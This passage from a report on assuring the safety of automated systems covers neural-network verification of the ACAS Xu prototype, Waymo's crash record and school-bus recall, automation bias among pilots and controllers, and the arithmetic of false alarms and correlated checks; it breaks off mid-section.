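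According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises the proposal, the global technical regulation requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and document a safety case. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles after they enter service and report what it finds. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), written about the draft, notes that the regulation sets no single performance figure that a vehicle must reach. This leaves room for different designs, but two national authorities could disagree about whether the same safety case is good enough.

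UN regulations adopted in June usually take effect early the following year. The global technical regulation will take longer because each country has to write its own law. Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its standards over the coming years. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, described the rules as "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" in the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. He cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

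### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Testing can miss rare failures, so researchers have tried to prove properties of neural networks mathematically. Their best-known example is a prototype of ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X. ACAS Xu advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its engineers stored the advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft computers might not have enough memory for it.

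Other engineers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe how they work. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. It takes in five numbers:

- ρ is the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet.
- θ is the direction to the intruder, measured from the drone's own heading.
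- ψ is the intruder's heading relative to the drone's.
- $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$ are the two speeds, in feet per second.

The network gives a score to each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system then issues the advice with the lowest score.

One of the properties that Katz and colleagues tested states that if the intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, with angles in radians:

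$$\left.\begin{aligned} &1500 \le \rho \le 1800, \quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06, \quad \psi \ge 3.10 \\ &v_{\text{own}} \ge 980, \quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960 \end{aligned}\right\} \;\Rightarrow\; s_{\text{clear}} > \min_a s_a$$

Here $s_a$ is the score for advice *a*, and $s_{\text{clear}}$ is the score for "clear of conflict". The right-hand side means that at least one turn scores better than "clear of conflict".

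To prove this, Katz and colleagues searched for a counterexample, a set of inputs that satisfies the left-hand side but not the right. Each network has 300 nodes that output max(0, *x*), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once each node is assigned one of these two cases, the whole network reduces to linear arithmetic, which the standard simplex method can solve. (This method is unrelated to the Simplex architecture for switching controllers.) But 300 nodes with two cases each allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

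Reluplex avoids trying them all. It lets some nodes temporarily hold inconsistent values and then repairs them. It considers a node's two possibilities separately only after repairing that node several times. For the head-on property, the solver needed 52,080 such splits and just under eight hours in total for the 42 networks it checked, and it found no counterexample in any of them. This result covers every value in the stated ranges, including those between the points a simulation would sample.

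Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The head-on property and five others held on every network where they applied. A seventh held on 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on four others. The solver also ran out of time on the broadest property, that a network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are well separated in height.

Two properties failed. In one case, the network's advice differed from the table's, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. In the other, 35 of 36 networks could rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice for a distant, slow intruder. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. A solver can find that a network breaks a requirement, but people have to decide whether the network or the requirement is wrong.

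The successful proofs also have limits. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a full guarantee. The head-on property also has little to do with avoiding a collision. At the stated speeds, the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so when they are 1,800 feet apart they have less than a second left. If they are at the same height, a strong turn would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so advice that could prevent the collision has to come much earlier. The property is still a useful check that the network does not give absurd advice.

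### Checking the whole encounter

Katz and colleagues examined one piece of advice at a time, but whether the aircraft collide depends on a sequence. The network advises a turn, the drone turns, and a second later the network gives new advice based on the new positions. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this complete loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

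They started from near-collisions, in which the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step, they identified the earlier positions that could have led there if the drone followed the networks' advice. If they reached a position where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart (10 nautical miles, the edge of the system's range), they had found a failure. To keep the search finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks, then replayed each failure without the rounding.

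The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the replay too. In one encounter, the network advised a turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the slow drone could not get out of the way in time. In another, the drone was already moving out of the path of an intruder approaching from behind, and the network turned the drone back into that path.

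A third failure seems to have come from how the system represents angles. A few seconds before the near-collision, the direction to the intruder passed directly behind the drone, and its recorded value jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. The advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one. The networks could fail in all these ways and still satisfy the head-on property, because that property covers a different situation and only a single moment.

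Random testing would have missed many of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of random simulated encounters, each with 1.5 million encounters, the number used to evaluate the original system. With both aircraft at the same height, each batch produced about 17 near-collisions. When the vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so most batches produced none. These numbers are not estimates of the danger in real airspace, because the researchers sampled speeds and directions evenly rather than matching how aircraft actually fly.

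They did prove that the version with rounded inputs avoids every near-collision, under the same ideal assumptions, if the drone flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots). The proof took 32 minutes. Few drones fly that fast, and the proof does not cover the original networks, which failed again at 964 feet per second.

These results show problems with the prototype, but they do not discredit proof as a method. The analysis found faults that earlier tests had missed and gave engineers the exact encounters in which they occurred. It did not examine the original table, so some of the faults, such as advising a turn too late for a slow drone, may have come from the table rather than the networks.

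### Why the proofs do not yet extend to language models

*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that considering each node's possibilities separately makes the search grow exponentially. Reluplex handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. Qwen3-8B, one of the small language models in Chang and colleagues' readback test, has about eight billion, or about 600,000 times as many.

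Language models also use a step called attention, which relates each word to the others by multiplying together numbers that all depend on the input. Reluplex can't divide this step into two linear cases as it does with max(0, *x*). Researchers have gradually extended the method to other kinds of network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), published nine years after the original, applies it to convolutional networks, which often process images. For much larger models, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* relies on a monitor instead of a proof about the model itself.

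Bak and Tran's method avoids the problem of network size because it only has to run the network, not analyze its internals, but it works only when the number of possible inputs is small. A call of 20 words or word fragments, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms. A designer could accept only fixed messages, as data link does. With 50 callsigns, three actions, 450 levels and 100 waypoints, a computer could test all 6.75 million possible messages. But an ordinary program can read messages in that format, so there would be little reason to use a language model.

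Even with more computing power, engineers would still have to define what to prove. The head-on property can be stated with only a few numbers and an inequality. But to prove that a model interprets every conditional clearance correctly, they would need an exact definition of the right interpretation for every possible wording. HAAWAII's developers did not know they needed a rule for "on conversion" until Icelandic controllers used the phrase.

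Researchers often try to prove a simpler property, that small changes to the input leave the answer unchanged. Katz and colleagues proved this for one ACAS Xu network around several test points. At one of them, input changes of up to 0.025 could not alter the advice, but changes of up to 0.05 could. Small changes to a sentence are harder to define usefully, because adding "uh" to a clearance should change nothing, while removing "after passing RIVER" changes when the aircraft may move.

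Engineers can state some narrower requirements exactly, such as that every command must contain the callsign of an aircraft on the frequency. An ordinary program can check this each time the model produces a command, so nobody has to prove that the model always meets the requirement. Checking that the model chose the right callsign is harder, and the available evidence for that is still test results. Even after fine-tuning, one model in Chang and colleagues' test underrated more than a tenth of the faulty readbacks.

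A developer with evidence this weak could still use the model where someone checks its output. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) applies this principle to AI tools used by approved organisations. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output for safety without that check. By the same reasoning, a language model that drafts clearances would need much less evidence if a controller properly checked every draft than if the controller had begun to send them unread.

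## The view that the operating record should decide

Some people think a vehicle's operating record should determine whether it stays in use, because the record is evidence of how the vehicle has behaved in service, while a safety case predicts how it will behave. Road users need a driverless car to hurt fewer of them than human drivers do, and only driving on a large scale can show whether it does. The record also includes mistakes made in situations that nobody thought to test, such as when a lorry hides a police officer.

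Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said that "these technologies should be judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles", which he contrasted with overreacting to a single viral video, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waiting for stronger proof can also do harm. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that introducing self-driving cars early, when they are slightly safer than human drivers, could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

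### What Waymo reports

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and injuries to anyone involved.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
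|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The ranges in the last column come from a standard calculation using the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply, which are about 183, 80 and 3. The ranges allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rates as exact. The count of three could rise, because Waymo uses the police report to classify an injury as serious and marks the case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time.

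An earlier peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo reported 92 per cent fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 82 per cent fewer injuring cyclists. The latest reductions are 93 and 86 per cent, so the advantage has lasted while total mileage has grown almost fivefold.

### An independent comparison

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made their own comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. They used crash reports that companies had to file with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. The reports cover even scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 159 of 736 crashes met this standard, even with the doubtful cases included. Sixty-four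 of the 159 involved Waymo cars operating without a driver.

Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, while human drivers had driven 222 billion in the same urban areas. A ratio of 0.32 in the table means that Waymo's rate was 32 per cent of the human rate.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
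| Known non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Waymo hit the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another car hit the Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The first three results are strong because even the upper end of each interval is well below 1. The pedestrian and cyclist results do not show whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was 3 per cent higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes.

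### Objections to the comparisons

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree that their judgements were subjective. For instance, if someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers usually assumed that nobody would have called the police. They also left seven Waymo crashes out of the injury count because their severity was unknown. Even if all seven had caused injuries, Waymo's injury rate would have been less than a third of the human rate.

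How Waymo compares with human drivers depends heavily on how the human benchmark is calculated. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles of human driving, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. Waymo focuses on the busy districts where its cars operate and adds an estimate for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues use only police-reported crashes, from a wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's injury rate is 90 per cent lower than the human rate on the company's figures and 76 per cent lower on theirs.

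Another problem is that driverless cars often travel empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 had nobody inside. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Since airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes, empty seats probably explain only a small part of the difference.

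Streetsblog USA (2026) describes the standard set by human drivers as "way too low". The human figures include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating this average does not make a car "safe". Waymo answers that it aims to measure the effect on roads as they are now. It also cites a study, still under peer review, that compared insurance claims for its cars over 25 million miles with those for recent human-driven models. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

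These results apply only to Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other companies do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which can show what kinds of crash a driverless car tends to have but not how often it crashes.

Figures for driverless operation also leave out injuries during testing with a person on board. Waymo's and Zoox's cars injured dozens of test drivers in 2025, some of whom suffered sprains and whiplash from sudden stops, according to a TechCrunch investigation described in Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. These injuries are part of developing the cars, but they do not change the comparison for the finished service.

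### How much driving is enough

Waymo correctly says that the uncertainty in comparing its crash rate with that of human drivers comes mainly from the number of crashes in its own fleet. This is its reply to critics who sometimes dismiss its mileage as tiny beside the trillions of miles that Americans drive each year. Its example has 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a rate 71 per cent below the human benchmark. This difference would remain statistically significant even if the human data covered only 10 million miles.

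Deaths are so rare that mileage becomes a serious problem. If a fleet has had no deaths, statisticians can estimate the highest plausible death rate with the rule of three. Suppose an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, which here are miles driven. The chance of seeing no events at all is:

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

The chance of seeing no events in *n* trials falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3, so after *n* trials without an event, the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a record with no events would have been unlikely.

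In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million vehicle miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive this far without a death:

$$n = \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

The 50 million Waymo miles in the IIHS study included no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, the true rate could have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the study were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and a fleet with the same rate would have about a one-in-three chance of having none in 50 million miles.

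Waymo's fleet has since driven much farther. Earlier in 2026, Waymo said the fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. If it kept up that pace after June, its total passed 350 million miles by the end of November.

That is more than 275 million, but the record is no longer free of deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but human crash figures also include drivers who were not at fault. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to publish a separate comparison for deaths.

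The number of miles required also depends on the human rate used for comparison. The 2.2 figure from the IIHS study counts each vehicle in a fatal crash and covers city streets but not freeways. A fleet would need only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse than that rate.

No fleet could realistically fly enough hours to confirm that it meets aviation's strictest limit, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The rule of three requires 3 billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years. An operating record can expose a badly designed aircraft much sooner, but it cannot confirm such a low failure rate while the design is still in use.

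### The school buses, before and after the update

Even if cars drive safely on average, supporters of this view also need to show that operating them leads companies to correct repeated mistakes. Waymo's trouble with school buses is a good test because the company, two school districts and federal regulators all followed it.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

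| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in the rate of illegal passes and find a software fault |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | The update reaches the whole fleet in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers the update it has already installed |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more school buses in Austin |
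| November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the remedy worked |

The first part of this sequence supports the view. Waymo found the fault by monitoring its own cars and updated all of them within eight weeks of the first incident it traced to the fault. A carmaker that had to wait for owners to visit a garage could not have acted so quickly.

But the violations continued. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update. That would not explain all of the later cases, because the district told CBS News that it issued a 20th citation after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

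The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, when the district's buses were running. Waymo refused, and its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the update had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area".

Waymo's explanation for the fault may also be incomplete. The company says the behaviour began with its software release of 20 August 2025. But The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta "since May", which suggests that at least one happened before the release. The pass on 12 January followed a remote agent's wrong answer, so it seems to have had a different cause.

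NHTSA's November 2026 query covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency opened it because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. It wants to find out what caused those incidents and whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

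The absence of citations since March is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and police or school officials can cite only the violations they learn of. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Austin's buses have enforcement cameras, while Atlanta depended on people witnessing violations.

Waymo's statement would be much more useful if it included the number of stopped buses the cars had met. For example, if the cars had met 3,000 and obeyed the signals every time, the highest plausible failure rate would be about one in 1,000 by the rule of three. Waymo should be able to produce this count from its cameras and logs.

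Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, estimates that Waymo's record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis. Waymo says that before deciding on the recall, its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but its recall report gives no rates. Neither has given enough evidence to settle whether the updated cars were better or worse than human drivers.

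### Why the average barely changes

A car can have an excellent overall record and still repeat a dangerous mistake in a rare situation, because that situation makes up so little of its driving. Suppose a driverless car has a fifth of the human crash rate on ordinary roads but ten times the human rate near stopped school buses. If one mile in 10,000 involves such a bus, the car's overall crash rate is 20.1 per cent of the human rate instead of 20.0 per cent, a difference too small to notice in a table of crash rates.

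The actual incidents had even less effect on the average. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault, so none of those illegal passes added to its crash rate. The same is true of most other cases in which its cars ignored instructions, such as when they ignored lane closures, which led to one of its November 2026 recalls. To find instruction errors in an operating record, researchers have to count violations and near misses in each kind of situation, as well as crashes.

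Waymo could have kept most of the reduction in injuries from its cars while avoiding much of the risk near school buses. Koopman suggests that it could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used bus-tracking software to keep them away from buses. The Austin district's request would have left the cars free to operate for nearly 16 hours a day. Supporters could reply that a car that greatly reduces injuries overall is worth having even if it does worse near school buses, but that would be a serious argument only if people had to choose between fewer injuries overall and safety near buses.

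Driverless cars also make the same mistakes in large numbers because they run the same software. Koopman notes that a person who passed stopped school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, and he suggests a similar points system for automated vehicles. Repeated violations could then force a company to stop operating in the situations its cars handle badly, without waiting for someone to get hurt.

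### New software and old miles

Each software update makes it less clear how much the earlier miles show about the system's safety. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. The company says the school-bus fault first appeared in its 20 August release, so the earlier miles could not have revealed it.

Waymo acknowledges that it combines crashes from different software releases. It says that separating them would leave too little data on each release, and that researchers commonly group several manufacturers' emergency braking systems similarly. Newer software also accounts for most of the data because the fleet has grown so fast. The company relies on separate tests and its safety case to approve each new release.

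Combining the records of different software releases is a reasonable way to estimate how many injuries the service has prevented so far. It is less reliable for predicting how the next release will behave, especially in rare situations, because one update can give every car the same new fault.

The faulty release was in wide use from about mid-September to mid-November 2025. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles in that time. By Waymo's latest benchmarks, human drivers would have had about 68 injury crashes over that distance, and its own cars about 12 at their average rate. Engineers could therefore detect a large rise in injury crashes within a single release. But at 4 million miles a week, the fleet would need about 16 months without a death to reach 275 million miles, and Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged throughout.

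## Whether a check can catch an instruction that sounds right

Waymo's crash rate alone would not have revealed its school-bus violations. Other checks also have gaps, which matter most when an instruction is wrong despite having the right format, a real callsign and a sensible number. Language models' replies in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* often had this problem. Supporters of human confirmation expect a person to notice that such an instruction does not fit the situation, while supporters of independent monitors expect people to miss it.

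### Three wrong instructions

Suppose a controller clears BAW123 to descend to flight level 80 after passing RIVER, and a language model turns the call into text for the cockpit. The model might write "flight level 70", which could put BAW123 at another aircraft's level, since controllers normally keep aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart vertically when they are close horizontally. Or it might get the level right but omit "after passing RIVER". A third example is the remote agent's "No" in Austin, which in effect gave a car permission to pass a stopped school bus.

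| Check | Flight level 70 instead of 80 | "After passing RIVER" missing | Permission to pass the school bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot reads back, controller compares | Detectable, because the numbers differ | Easy to miss, because everything the pilot repeats is right | No readback, and a person made the error |
| Monitor that measures distance to other traffic | Detectable only if another aircraft is near | Detectable only once the crossing aircraft is close | Undetected if nothing is in the car's path |
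| Tests of the model before use | Easy to measure | Measurable, and models do badly at it | Detectable only if the tests include wrong answers from remote staff |
| Operating record | Visible if the crew or controller reports it | Visible if the crew or controller reports it | Visible if someone counts violations as well as crashes |

In some airspace, each aircraft transmits the level its crew has set on the autopilot, and software compares this with the level the controller has entered. This would catch a crew that set 70 after a correct clearance to 80. It would not catch the missing condition, because the crew set the right level but descended too soon. To detect that, the software would need a record of the condition and the aircraft's position when the descent began.

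TCAS could still prevent a collision with the crossing aircraft, but it would normally command a climb or descent only in the last half-minute or so. By then the two aircraft might already be closer than the rules allow.

A distance-based monitor may not flag an instruction to pass a stopped school bus, because the bus is in another lane and the formula for following distance applies only to a vehicle ahead. The danger is a child who has not yet stepped into view. A rule about limited visibility might slow the car, but the law requires it to wait. Engineers could add a rule against passing a bus with its stop arms out, but the monitor would then have to recognise the bus and its arms, probably from the same camera images used by the software it checks.

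### How pilots and controllers respond to wrong advice

In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang, Feger and colleagues tested whether professional pilots would notice that a sensible-looking recommendation had left something out. In a flight simulator, 32 pilots were approaching Hamburg when a power cut closed the airport. A tablet recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But other flights bound for Hamburg would divert there too, and Hanover was running out of room. The software did not consider traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it ignored anything missing from its table of airports.

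Each pilot used one of four versions of the software:

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Considered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Airport data only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Warnings about airports throughout the flight, no recommendations | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Warnings throughout the flight, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The difference between six and one is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. It also overstates how much the recommendations changed the pilots' thinking, because two of the pilots without AI avoided Hanover for reasons other than traffic. Still, only two of the eight pilots with recommendations thought of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside and come up with their own options. The pilots had enough time in this scenario, so haste does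 not explain the result.

The researchers' hand-tuned scoring formula produced the recommendations, so the experiment did not test how pilots respond to a language model's explanations. But it shows how bad advice could lead to a clearance for Hanover that a readback would not expose as a mistake.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, studied a different problem, in which the automation misses a danger and a person has to notice it. They gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task over three half-hour sessions. The automation missed six of 30 conflicts and handled the rest correctly. For half the students, it resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. For the rest, it highlighted aircraft at the same level on converging paths and left the decision to the student.

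Students who made the decisions themselves responded faster to the conflicts that the automation missed. In both groups, students resolved fewer of these conflicts when their workload was higher than usual for them or when they were more tired. The role of trust is less clear. Students resolved more missed conflicts when they trusted the automation more than usual, but in the team's earlier study, rising trust slowed responses.

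Working controllers would probably do better than students. But this automation failed in one conflict out of five, far more often than anyone would accept in service. People may find it harder to stay alert for a failure that happens once a month. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* links lapses in attention to missed conflicts and late responses in incident and accident records, and notes that shifts regularly exceed six hours.

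*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that vigilance declines outside the laboratory much as it does inside, and that drivers in automated cars become worse at detecting critical events over time. This is a reply to the psychologist Peter Hancock, who has argued that the decline is largely a product of how laboratories design their experiments. The findings are good reason to expect the problem in people who supervise vehicles, but they do not give a miss rate for any particular job.

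There is less evidence about remote staff. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, had 23 people help automated vehicles past roadworks, with up to four requests at once. The study compared ways of giving a vehicle a path but did not test whether people would reject a wrong proposal from the vehicle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment outside transport in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. A remote agent who can accept a path with one click but has to draw a better one by hand may likewise be less likely to correct a wrong path.

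### Evidence for human checking

Results can vary widely in medical experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

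Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger. The pathologists had made their own estimates before seeing the advice, which may have made them harder to mislead. A randomised experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, supports this explanation.

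Supporters of human confirmation can also point to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). It found that several of the studies reporting automation bias had used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did work similar to their own jobs. Zhang and colleagues' pilots are a counterexample, so expertise seems to reduce the bias without eliminating it.

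*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British controllers, reports the most favourable finding from air traffic control. The controllers' existing tools are not always dependable, but the work remains safe because controllers have learned from experience, and from one another, when to trust each tool. This is a good reason to keep experienced controllers involved, but the study does not measure how many wrong instructions they catch. Knowing when to trust a tool also depends on it failing in familiar ways, and a language model might fail differently after an update. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) therefore recommends training controllers in the strengths and limits of AI agents, protecting their expertise, and monitoring the agents continuously.

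People also reject good advice, so a human checker, like software, has a false alarm rate as well as a miss rate. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In an experiment described in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, controllers received their own earlier solutions, presented as the computer's, and rejected them in 25 per cent of cases.

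### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose, for illustration, that pilots make 10,000 readbacks and 1 per cent are wrong. A check catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones but also flags 5 per cent of the correct ones.

| | Readbacks | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Correct | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are real. The check is useful in principle, since an unflagged readback has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, but so many false alarms may lead the controller to ignore the real ones too.

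As communication improves, a smaller share of the alarms are real. If pilots made a tenth as many errors, the same check would give 9 real alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2 per cent would be real.

Accuracy in a laboratory test does not show how many false alarms a check would raise. In Chang and colleagues' readback test, 700 of 1,000 readbacks were wrong, so a program that labelled everything wrong would have scored 70 per cent. Without special prompts or training, the six models scored between 71 and 79 per cent. The best fine-tuned model scored 94.6 per cent, which leaves 54 mistakes. Its false alarm rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 54 were wrong readbacks that it missed, to 18 per cent, if all were correct readbacks that it flagged. The higher rate would produce 1,782 false alarms in the example above. A buyer would need false alarms and missed errors reported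 separately.

### Choosing the threshold

Most automatic checks produce a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors and also flags more correct readbacks. Continuing the illustration, the same check might perform like this at three settings:

| Threshold | Errors caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
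| High | 70 | 99 | 41% |
| Medium | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Low | 98 | 1,485 | 6% |

Moving from high to medium catches 20 more errors at the price of 396 more false alarms, or about 20 for each error. Moving from medium to low catches only eight more, at about 124 false alarms each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the errors could do. If *p* is the probability that a particular readback is wrong, an alarm is worth raising when:

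$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{false}}$ measures how bad a false alarm is, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ measures how bad a missed error is. If a missed error is 100 times as bad, the check should raise an alarm whenever *p* is above about 1 per cent. A designer could therefore set a low threshold for runway crossings and a high one for radio frequencies.

In the formula, every false alarm does the same harm, but the hundredth in a shift probably does more than the first because the controller trusts the check less by then. Designers also have to choose what happens after an alarm. More false alarms are acceptable if the system quietly marks a screen than if it interrupts the controller or stops a vehicle.

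### Why two checks can miss the same error

If one check misses too many wrong instructions, a second can be added. Two checks that each miss 10 per cent of wrong instructions would together miss only 1 per cent if their misses were unrelated, but the misses may be related, as with paired sensors on cars.

Suppose instead that a fifth of each check's misses come from a shared cause that defeats both. Those misses make up 2 per cent of the wrong instructions. Each check also misses another 8 per cent for its own reasons, and these coincide only occasionally:

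$$0.02 + (0.08 \times 0.08) \approx 0.026$$

Together, the two checks miss about 2.6 per cent, more than two and a half times the expected figure. Adding a third check with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 2.1 per cent, and adding more such checks would never bring it below 2 per cent.

Several of the arrangements proposed for vehicles have a shared cause of this kind:

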